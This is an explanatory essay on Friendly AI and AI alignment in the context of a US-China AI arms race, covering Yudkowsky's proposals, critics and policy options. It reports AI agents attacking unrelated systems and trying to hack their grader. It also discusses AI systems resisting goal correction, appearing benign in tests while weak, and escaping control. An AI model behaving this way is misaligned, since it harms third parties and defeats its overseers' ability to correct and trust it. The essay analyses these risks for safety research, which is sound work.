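# Friendly AI as a Defensive Research Programme in an Arms Race: What the Term Means and How the Work Could Be Organised

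## Rival programmes and the danger of unsafe AI

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whose own goals reliably lead it to benefit people and not harm them. The term dates from around 2001. Most researchers now talk about alignment instead, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Advocates of Friendly AI expected from the start to build it in competition with careless or hostile projects. Their work is therefore a kind of defensive research programme, an organised effort to protect people from dangerous AI or AI-made weapons by building either safe AI or protective tools. Several states and their militaries are now trying to get ahead of one another in AI. Supporters of a defensive programme disagree sharply about who should run it.

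### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. A single system that could draft a contract, diagnose a rash and learn a new trade about as fast as a capable graduate would qualify, but a program that only translates would not. Definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the editors let each contributor choose one. They note that most definitions include valuable tasks, human-level performance or better, broad scope and some autonomy. Miles Brundage, one of the contributors, finds the term so vague that he instead forecast something more concrete. He expects that by the end of 2027, unless people make significant efforts to prevent it, computers will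 do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than humans.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess engine doesn't qualify because it only plays chess, but a system that outdid the best physicists, generals and lawyers at their work would. The arguments about an arms race depend on this meaning. In news from 2026, the term can be broader, because President Trump dislikes the word "AI" and the White House now uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said in September that both governments had agreed to the new name. The Chinese text of the agreement uses "AI" throughout, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows.

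An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that results when AI systems improve AI, each generation speeding up the next. Suppose a system needs a year to design its successor, and every successor works twice as fast as its designer. The next step takes six months, the one after that takes three, and ten generations arrive in just under two years instead of ten. Real progress is unlikely to be this regular, because projects also have to wait for chips, electricity and experiments. But AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies where this is happening, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

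A decisive advantage is a technological lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. A state would have one if it could disable every enemy missile, on land and at sea, before any launched, but not if it only had somewhat better tanks.

Dual-use technology serves both protection and attack, or both civilian and military ends. For example, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash any computer running the system. The same discovery lets a defender repair the software and an attacker break it.

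### Three races under one name

People use "AI arms race" to mean a build-up of AI weapons, a contest between companies, or a contest between states to reach superintelligence first. They often switch between these meanings within an argument, which matters because the three problems have different remedies.

The weapons build-up is the most familiar of the rival programmes. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. During the war with Iran that followed, the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Its targeting software combined a system from the defence contractor Palantir with Anthropic's Claude. Ferguson thinks press accounts almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but still frighten America's adversaries. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and the rapid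 targeting did not reopen it.

Companies race for customers, investment and the prestige of the best model. Ferguson puts the number of serious competitors at around five, perhaps only two. He recommends a binding agreement between them to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and arms control between the United States and China. He expects arms control to help with the companies' agreement too, because companies would have less need to compete so hard if the two governments competed less fiercely.

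Writers on Friendly AI worry most about a race between states to be first to superintelligence. The classic statement of this worry is an extended abstract that Shulman and Armstrong wrote in 2011 for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Carl Shulman then worked at the Singularity Institute, a research group that by that time concentrated on the risks of advanced AI and on Friendly AI. The abstract was about governments, and a reader commenting on the online version reasonably asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too, though IBM, the company the reader suggested, was the wrong example.

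### Why a lead of months could be enough

Shulman and Armstrong begin by setting drones aside. Automated weapons change how wars go, but they do not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries. A state that lags slightly in drones still has its older weapons, including nuclear ones, which deter an attacker however good the attacker's drones are.

The speed of technological progress after advanced AI could upset the balance. Suppose a state launches a secret crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, which it uses to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only a few months behind may then be many technological generations behind in what it can build, until it has an intelligence explosion of its own. Shulman and Armstrong give no figure for the speed-up, but as an illustration, if AI made research a hundred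 times faster, six months would bring fifty years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap between the propeller bombers of 1945 and the stealth aircraft of 1995. A lead of one generation in weapons seldom lets a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed enemy, but they argue that a lead of many generations is much more likely to do so.

The nuclear record suggests that one government could be months ahead of the others. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed extensive espionage to follow the United States within four years. Any state that distrusts its rivals with such power, or wants it for itself, therefore has a strong reason to push AI research hard and keep the results under government control.

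Two of the argument's conditions are open to doubt. The leader must keep its secrets, and its lead must last long enough for an intelligence explosion. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, judges that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected open-source models, foreign programs and other uncontrolled actors to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. That is a short technological lead, but it is still long enough for the 2011 scenario if the explosion happens quickly, before anyone steals the leader's work.

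The argument also holds only if many generations of progress would be enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, rejects this. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, against a defender who can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon's case seems strong for leads like those in the historical record, but it is harder to apply to a fifty-year gap, since no nuclear power has ever faced one.

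Who is right may not matter much for the race itself, however. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its missiles may attack first, even if the rival could never have done it.

### Losing control and being dominated

Such a race can end badly if the winner loses control of its AI, or if the winner keeps control and dominates everyone else.

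Loss of control is the older worry in the Friendly AI literature. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm summarise it this way: a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than people that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. The AI would not need to be malicious. Shulman and Armstrong explain the danger by observing that resources and protection from attack help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire both. Such a system might also look benevolent in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm later, when it is strong, so testing alone would not distinguish it from a benevolent one.

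Amodei describes a small-scale episode from 2026 that he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears a more capable swarm with similar goals.

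Domination can occur without any malfunction, when an AI does exactly what its owners ask and they ask for power. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent and might lead to lasting totalitarianism. On a podcast in autumn 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, named two ways AI could go really wrong. One was loss of control, and the other was that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else," as quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

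Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk that one group uses it to dominate everyone else, and vice versa. Suppose four companies in one country are within a few months of each other in AI development, and each skips some testing to keep up. If the government merges them into a single guarded project with no close domestic rival, the project can spend a year checking how its AI behaves, which lowers the chance of losing control. But whoever commands the project then commands the most capable AI in the world, and no competitor can push back. Breaking the project up again would stop any one group from dominating the rest, but it would also give all four companies a reason to skip tests.

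Shulman and Armstrong mention both halves of this example but do not contrast them. They think it very probable that "abundant time and centralized careful efforts" would avoid an AI catastrophe. A national monopoly would also be a centralised effort. Altman told the podcast that several competing AI efforts would be better for the world. But in a series of posts in September 2026, which La Nación's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI* translates at length, he conceded that avoiding both dangers means taking a narrow middle path, on which one country or laboratory could still end up with too much power.

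The dilemma is harder to escape between states because no government above them can order a merger or a break-up. A leading state that stops to test its AI may be overtaken, but if it presses on, it may build something it cannot control, and the accident would threaten its rival's citizens as much as its own. Amodei describes the dilemma for democracies, which may simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers if they abstain from building it, but would be reckless to build it too fast. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks why the winning country would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Anyone who favours racing as a way to avoid domination needs to answer that question.

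### Who is racing in late 2026

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress in the most capable models, and doubts that the others will catch up. The other American contenders are Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. China's main laboratories are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched the leading American models, even though the US has limited sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. Washington attributes part of that performance to smuggled or remotely rented chips and to unauthorised copying of American models, but Beijing rejects the accusations.

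Trump declared in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he rejected Amodei's call to slow AI development, even though Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all expressed support for it. His administration's stated national strategy is "global AI dominance". Xi Jinping, by contrast, told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, although Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. Ferguson rates China's military as a peer of America's in surface ships, conventional missiles and drones, but as clearly behind in AI.

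China may not be racing for superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 measures success by adoption, with targets of 70 per cent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A *Foreign Policy* article, which Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises in Russian, compares American fears with those of the 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. American companies also gain from the alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used the Chinese threat to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. These are good reasons to doubt that Beijing shares Washington's goal, but they are weaker evidence that no race exists. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by only a few months, so Beijing could change its aims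 quickly.

People who want defensive research to go ahead under these conditions have proposed four ways to organise it. Some want an independent project, outside any government, to build Friendly AI before anyone else builds something worse. Others want a leading state to fund Friendly AI alongside its military programme, so that the country most likely to win is also working on safety. A third group wants rival states to develop safe AI together, because an accident would harm all of them. The rest hold that the race must slow down or stop first, because no programme can make AI safe at the speed a race requires.

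## What "Friendly AI" has meant since 2001

The original definition of Friendly AI covers everybody, including the citizens of a rival state. Later writers loosened it, and under some of their definitions a government could build a Friendly AI and use it to bomb its neighbours. Anyone who proposes a Friendly AI programme therefore has to explain which definition they mean.

### Goals the AI holds as its own

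The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Spam filters are too simple to qualify, but the category includes superintelligences, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI is stupid or misinformed. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain a superintelligence by force.

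In the technical sense, marked by the capital F, a Friendly AI is one whose behaviour people would recognise as benevolent. It need not be chatty or have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky informally summarised Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", although he warned that these words would make sense only to a human. His glossary describes an AI that does what you ask "as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else".

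Yudkowsky thought that imposing rules, the obvious way to get such behaviour, would fail. In Isaac Asimov's stories from the 1940s, for example, robots may not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with that law, and must protect themselves when neither law forbids it. Suppose an AI wants only to finish a dam quickly, and a rule forbids it to flood an inhabited valley. It doesn't care about the villagers, so it might cut off their food until they leave. The programmers then add a rule against starving people, and another to stop the AI from deleting its rules. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it gets better at finding the next gap. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp" and thought the programmers had lost well before this point: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

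He wanted "unity of will" instead, meaning that the AI would arrive at the same wishes as a well-meaning person because it cared about the same things. People who decide to cross a street don't need a contract forbidding them to pave it over or to spend the rest of their lives crossing it, because they know why they want to get to the other side. Similarly, an AI that cared about the villagers would look for another site for the dam even without a rule about valleys.

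An AI that holds its goals as its own might, however, defend them against correction. Suppose its programmers tell it to minimise deaths in a hospital, and it starts turning away dying patients. If that goal is fixed, the AI has a reason to resist any change to it, since a hospital that admits the dying will record more deaths. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI treat its current goals as guesses about what Friendliness is, and its programmers' statements as evidence. The AI would then have a reason to accept corrections, since they could improve its guesses.

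Yudkowsky wanted to base the AI's values on what nearly all humans share, so that the programmers' own tastes would not matter in the end. He expected altruistic wishes to add up and selfish ones to cancel out, since each person's selfishness favours a different person. In his example, a boy demands all of a chocolate bar and a girl proposes equal halves. Yudkowsky thought the fair answer was half each, not a compromise that gives the boy three quarters because he asked for more.

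Yudkowsky also set a political requirement. Some uncertainty about the right definition of Friendliness would always remain, and one person might do slightly better under one version than another, but any such difference had to be tiny compared with what everyone would gain from a Friendly AI. If everyone could live free of disease, for example, it would hardly be worth fighting over who gets the better view.

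### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) later proposed a more specific goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the first Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser, and act where those wishes agree. He used "volition" to mean the wish behind a particular choice. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is box B even though his decision is box A.

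Extrapolating a volition means predicting how it would change under better conditions. The AI would do this for every living person, giving no extra weight to governments or its own programmers.

1. **People know more.** A farmer upstream wants a dam because she expects it to end the droughts. If she knew that the reservoir would fill with silt within ten years, she would prefer wells.
2. **They think faster.** She would also have time to compare the wells with a dozen other schemes that she has never considered.
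3. **They are more the people they wish they were.** A man downstream wants to blow up the dam because he hates the people who built it. He believes that hatred is a bad reason to act and would like to be free of it, so the AI gives this wish little or no weight.
4. **They have grown up further together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another through argument and shared experience. It does not imagine each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.
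5. **The AI looks for agreement.** It acts on wishes that are strong, clear and widely shared after all these changes.

People's extrapolated selves may still disagree, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle this by majority vote. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. The AI could stop the poisoning of the river if almost everyone's extrapolated self opposed it, but would leave people to decide who should get the water if their extrapolated selves remained divided. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young Friendly AI would ask a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way rather than guess.

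Yudkowsky had not settled on these rules. Before publishing the essay, he began to worry that a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove later, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He demoted the rules to possible additions and left open how the starting version should handle conflict. He also wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

The proposal is a starting procedure more than a plan for how people should live. Humanity's extrapolated wish might be to replace the AI with a different one, a constitution or nothing. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He saw a problem with any such veto. An American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage and vetoed a future better than his own time.

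Moral progress is the best argument for this indirect approach. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had written their values into machines that then took control of the future. Slavery might have become permanent. Today's values probably contain mistakes too, and a list of approved principles would preserve them.

### Could it reassure a rival state?

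One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. He explained this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, careful and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. He might listen if they asked him to extrapolate beyond his own errors and to include all of humanity. They expect Islam to win once people know more, and he expects something else, but both can accept the same procedure.

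The argument holds only if builders are cautious and willing to share. Yudkowsky set aside projects that want to take over the world and those too arrogant to doubt their own values. He then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and answered, "I honestly don't know."

States are a harder case than cautious programmers. Suppose the United States announces that its superintelligence will follow humanity's extrapolated volition. To trust this, China's leaders would have to believe that the promise is sincere, that the code carries it out and that the programmers have made no serious error. They would see a secretive American project with a great deal of computing power, just as they would if Washington were planning to dominate them. Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that an outsider could check some design features of a Friendly AI but would struggle to check whether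 its makers had achieved unity of will.

Even a government that believed the promise might dislike it, because the procedure counts people and gives governments no standing. A ruling party that suspects its citizens would stop supporting it if they knew more has strong reason to object, even if the citizens would do well. Democracies might object too. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population and the United States about 4 per cent. Coherence is not decided by head count, but an American president would still have to explain to voters why their country had paid for an AI that gives them such a small say.

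The economist Robin Hanson made the objection bluntly in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky protested in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that it was unfair to describe his plan as total war on the rest of humanity, since programmers would not give the AI their own values. He called choosing its values "an extremely meta operation". Hanson replied underneath that a preference for one such procedure is still a preference. He said many people would not be grateful to live under it and would see the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs it all.

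Yudkowsky is right about the morality, but his answer doesn't address Hanson's point, which is about how others will react. A state that feels threatened may attack before it finds out how fair the AI is. The same discussion raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion that takes two years and becomes visible after one, which would give the rest of the world a year to destroy the AI. Extrapolated volition could still help a little. A government that expects to lose the race would probably rather lose to an AI that considers its citizens' wishes than to one that obeys a foreign general. The offer is much less attractive to a government that thinks it can win.

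### Friendly products and friendly projects

In the same debate, Hanson distinguished two ideas that the phrase "Friendly AI" can refer to. One is a friendly product, an AI that cooperates with its makers and does not turn on them, and the other is a friendly project, whose winners treat the losers well. Yudkowsky replied that he was mainly concerned with the product, although extrapolated volition also addresses the project because it includes the losers' wishes.

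A national AI project can easily be unfriendly even if the AI it produces is friendly. Suppose a country called Norland builds a superintelligence before its rival, Sudland. The cabinet tells the AI to remove the threat from Sudland's missiles, if possible without killing anyone. The AI asks sensible questions, reports every step and would stop immediately if a minister told it to. Overnight, it disables Sudland's launchers through flaws in their control network. Norland then orders Sudland to disband its army, hand over its ports and accept laws its citizens cannot vote on.

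The AI has not deceived or disobeyed anyone in Norland. It passed all of Norland's safety tests, and the results were accurate, because the tests measured whether the AI does what Norland wants. Better tests would not have helped Sudland and might have made its position worse, since a cabinet that trusts its AI will use it sooner.

The opposite failure is also possible. Norland might sign a generous treaty that gives Sudland a third of the AI's profits and a veto over military uses, and then lose control of the AI, which kills people in both countries.

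Hanson was fairly relaxed about races between AI projects. He thought they usually produce only moderate inequality, that leaks and shared standards narrow it, and that competitors can merge, exchange information or buy shares in each other. If Sudland's pension funds owned 40 per cent of Norland's AI company, Sudland would profit from Norland's success. Such shareholdings work well between companies because a court can make the winner pay. A state with a decisive advantage could cancel the shares, and no court could stop it. Hanson's remedy therefore suits a race that ends in a modest lead better than the decisive win that worried Shulman and Armstrong.

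### A definition that leaves room for weapons

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that the US government should support research on Friendly AI. He cited Yudkowsky's summary about pain, death, coercion and stupidity, but then gave a narrower, weaker definition of Friendly AI as AI with human-like cognitive capacity "which will not autonomously decide to harm humans".

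The important word is "autonomously". An AI that guides an aircraft to destroy a target that an officer chose remains Friendly because it has carried out somebody else's decision to harm people, whereas an AI that launches a war nobody ordered is not Friendly. Some orders fall between these cases. If an officer tells a swarm of drones to destroy every armed vehicle in a valley, and the drones choose which vehicles to hit and when, McGinnis's wording does not settle whether the officer or the drones decided to harm the people inside.

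McGinnis also suggested a somewhat stricter version, in which a Friendly AI should not harm humans or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity". A drone that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and attacks it has not decided to harm children, but it has harmed them through stupidity. A drone that correctly identifies soldiers and kills them on command is neither malevolent nor stupid, so both of his versions allow it. Yudkowsky's glossary would not, because the soldiers are people and carrying out the request hurts them.

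McGinnis argued that military robots could make wars less deadly, since an army with no soldiers at risk can more often use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons. He saw no necessary conflict between AI weapons and Friendly AI, because weapons need not involve the kind of AI that could displace humanity. That seemed reasonable when the typical example was a Predator drone, but it is less convincing now that, as Ferguson describes, the Pentagon's targeting software includes a general-purpose model like Claude. The same kind of system can help choose targets, write software and help design its successor.

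His definition is still practical, since a defence ministry could accept it immediately and engineers could test much of it. But it requires only the product to be friendly. Norland's AI would meet it because the cabinet, rather than the AI, decided to attack.

### From Friendliness to alignment

In early 2014 "Friendly AI", the term Yudkowsky coined, was still the usual one in this field. Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), and Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used it in the title of their essay. From about 2015 researchers increasingly wrote about "AI alignment". *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing "value alignment", the phrase from which "AI alignment" grew.

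Much of the content of Friendly AI carried over into later work. Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Uncertainty had the same purpose in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, where the AI treats its goals as guesses and so can accept correction. Yudkowsky and his colleagues used a related term, "corrigibility", for an AI's willingness to let people change its goals or switch it off, without resisting or manipulating them.

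However, the new word, "aligned", doesn't suggest goodwill towards people in general, as "friendly" does. It is incomplete until somebody adds what the AI is aligned with, and speakers often leave that out. Suppose an army officer asks an AI for a program that will shut down a rival country's power grid.

- An AI aligned with its **user** writes the program, because the officer wants it.
- An AI aligned with the **company** that made it checks whether the company's rules and its contract with the army permit the work.
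- An AI aligned with the **state** checks whether the officer has the authority to order the attack, and helps if so.
- An AI aligned with **humanity** also considers the patients in the rival country's hospitals, and may refuse.

AI companies in 2025 and 2026 mostly combined the first two. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rulebook for its models, ranked the company's rules above instructions from businesses that build on the models, and those instructions above requests from users. Governments have added their own demands. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to uphold "core socialist values", which is alignment with a state, or at least with its ruling party. In November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to be kept under human control but did not specify which people should control it.

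Some failures count as misalignment in every sense of the term. When AI agents attacked unrelated computers in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, they served neither their users nor their company, and no government had asked for the attack. Technical research concentrates on failures like this, which all sides in a race have an interest in preventing. That research can succeed completely and still leave open whether an AI should obey an order to attack. A minister who calls a military AI "aligned" may therefore be telling the truth but mean only that it follows orders.

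The term "Friendly AI" is still used, but with a milder meaning. Sun and colleagues redefine it as building systems that put human safety first and foster "mutual respect, understanding, and trust between humans and AI". They include explainable AI, privacy protection, fairness and software that responds to people's emotions. A bank's program that explains why it refused a loan would count as Friendly AI under this definition. Such work is useful, but it has little to do with an AI that could overpower a country. A recent paper with "Friendly AI" in its title may use either meaning, so readers need to check which one applies.

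### Can anyone specify or guarantee Friendliness?

Stricter definitions of Friendly AI are harder to implement. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman argue that nobody will ever be able to guarantee friendly behaviour, because better software and more computing power do not solve ethical problems. A guarantee would require forecasting countless possible outcomes and general agreement on how good or bad each one is. An AI that manages floods might know exactly how much water is coming and still have to choose between protecting an old town and a larger new suburb, and people who accept the same forecast can disagree about which to protect.

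Yudkowsky would reply that extrapolated volition doesn't need everyone to agree today, and that an AI following it would hold back where people would still disagree after reflection. This helps with disputes that can wait, but during a flood, an AI that leaves the gates alone has still chosen which of the two places to flood.

The word "guarantee" also covers two different promises, that an AI will keep its values and that the outcome will be good. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted strong assurance that an AI would keep its values through a billion changes to its own code, because testing alone would not be enough. Stable values are not necessarily good ones, and Keiper and Schulman's objection is mainly about that. He claimed less about the overall risk, writing in 2001 that nothing is perfectly safe and that the remaining risk should be small compared with the danger of catastrophe from unfriendly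 AI or advanced weapons. The critics are right that nobody can guarantee good outcomes. That is a poor reason to stop trying if the alternative is an AI that nobody has tried to make safe, but it is a good reason to distrust any government that claims to have a guarantee.

*Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly* (Boyles and Joaquin, 2020) criticises Muehlhauser and Bostrom's suggestion that machines could work out what we would value if we were wiser. It argues that programmers would have to supply endless "if" conditions, that nobody has spelled out the ideal values the machine is supposed to reach, and that it isn't clear why the conditions should lead to those values.

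Sun and colleagues illustrate the trouble with conditions using the inference that if the weather is good, we can play outside. The inference fails if the playground is closed, and one can always think of another exception. But this difficulty is serious only if programmers must write out every condition. Yudkowsky never expected them to, because he thought an ordinary computer program had no hope of extrapolating volition and that only a generally intelligent AI could learn to do it. Present-day language models already answer many what-if questions that their developers did not anticipate, so this part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2020.

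A harder problem is that people who knew more would not necessarily be better. A torturer might only become more skilful. Yudkowsky tried to solve this by having the AI also extrapolate people's wish to be better, as with the man who hates his neighbours and would like to stop. But a person who is proud of hating the neighbours has no such wish to extrapolate. Yudkowsky also pointed out that anyone who thinks other people are rotten must be comparing them with something nicer, which a human mind also imagined. This shows that people have ideals, but not that their ideals would converge. Yudkowsky hoped the method would find "the light in human nature", but said he was not sure it would.

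The Foresight Institute's *Do we need friendly AI* is more sharply dismissive, comparing the whole effort to redoing moral philosophy from scratch and getting it right this time. This criticism only partly applies to extrapolated volition, since Yudkowsky wanted humanity, rather than himself, to answer the moral questions. But somebody still has to answer some of them to set up the procedure, such as deciding that it counts living humans but not chimpanzees, and how it treats infants, whose present wishes are a poor guide to the adults they will become. Yudkowsky admitted that such starting choices could have a huge effect on the future, even if humanity can revise them later.

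These difficulties give a state in an arms race reason to prefer the looser definitions. Engineers can test in an afternoon whether an AI stops when an officer tells it to, though passing does not prove that it always will. They have no comparable test for whether it acts on what humanity would want if it were wiser. A government with only a year to spare and a rival close behind is likely to build the AI it can test, which will mainly serve that government's interests.

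## The view that an independent project should build Friendly AI first

In 2001, the Singularity Institute planned for a small non-profit project to work out how to make an AI Friendly, build it before anyone built something worse, and rely on it to protect everyone from then on. It did not want to leave the work to governments in a hurry. Yudkowsky gave the reasons in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, years before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

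### Regulation, bans and selective support

Yudkowsky thought that frightened people prefer a policy that promises to remove a danger completely, even when a more modest policy is safer. Suppose a modest plan carries a 20 per cent risk of human extinction, while a more ambitious plan has a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 per cent chance of leaving it at 90 per cent. The ambitious plan ends in extinction about 86 per cent of the time, but it can feel better because it offers some chance of complete safety. He thought bans on AI appealed to people for this reason, and he paid particular attention to what happens when a policy only partly succeeds.

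Yudkowsky expected regulation to require the wrong things. Legislators would choose rules that sound safe, such as Asimov's laws in a form no AI could override. They might also see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and forbid it, although programmers would need that ability to correct their mistakes. He compared such rules to a law requiring modular code (code in self-contained pieces). Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. A review board would do some good if one of the leading projects were less competent than the board, but it would impose its ideas on all the better projects too. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

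Yudkowsky thought relinquishment, or giving up a technology altogether, was impossible. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for it in a 2000 magazine article, writing that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of a state that ignored the ban, then of a faction, and finally of a lone hacker. A ban on human cloning can succeed by keeping cloning rare and expensive, but a ban on AI would fail if someone built a self-improving AI even once. In the meantime, the ban would drive AI projects out of public view and stop researchers from sharing their knowledge of Friendliness, so the lead would pass to states or groups that cared less about it. He suggested that anyone who believed in worldwide relinquishment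 should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

Yudkowsky endorsed a policy of selective support, which means choosing the technology you prefer and speeding it up. Its great advantage is that it can work without a minimum level of political power. If only 30 of 100 legislators vote for a ban, the ban fails, but if 30 donors each pay for a researcher, the project has 30 researchers. He wanted Friendly AI to come before other powerful technologies, such as molecular machines, because an AI can have a conscience and could help with later dangers. He also expected Friendly AI to favour defensive inventions over weapons.

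However, selective support also has a threshold, because the project must succeed before a careless rival does. A project that is only nearly finished by then has protected nobody, and the rival may have used its published results. Yudkowsky's plan partly allowed for this, because the institute also tried to persuade other projects to adopt its theory, which could help even if another project won.

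### What Friendliness would cost in a race

The plan was realistic only if a careful project could keep up with careless ones. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If a careless project needed 1,000 programmer-years, a careful one would need at most 1,100, and could make up the difference with a slightly larger staff or one good idea. He thought differences in funding and talent would matter far more. His estimate was a prediction from his own theory, since nobody had built such an AI.

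Checking also takes time, which extra staff cannot always shorten. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that is improving itself waits for its programmers to catch up. In one version, the AI would stop trying to grow and call the programmers after making 50,000 unreviewed improvements. If it still reached 51,000, it would shut down until they arrived. But he added that the whole process had to be quick compared with the project's lead. A team two weeks ahead might have a few days for checks, compared with the months that a two-year lead could allow. A close race therefore weakens this safeguard even if everyone involved wants to use it.

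More computing power makes the problem worse, because it makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier to understand. Yudkowsky thought the intelligence needed to create AI would fall as computers improved, until the most capable project had enough. The people who succeeded at that point would have to be brilliant, and he hoped they would understand Friendliness too. Some years later, any good hacker might be able to build AI. He concluded that delay was dangerous and that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI became possible.

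With very abundant computing power, a project could also use directed evolution, which means generating enormous numbers of programs, keeping those that perform best, varying them and repeating. Nobody designs how the resulting program thinks, so giving it particular values is harder, and Friendliness could become the largest part of the programmers' work. A project that skipped this work would finish ahead of the others. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". He gave no calculation, but if each project has a 5 per cent chance of skipping the work, the chance that none does is about 60 per cent with ten projects and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

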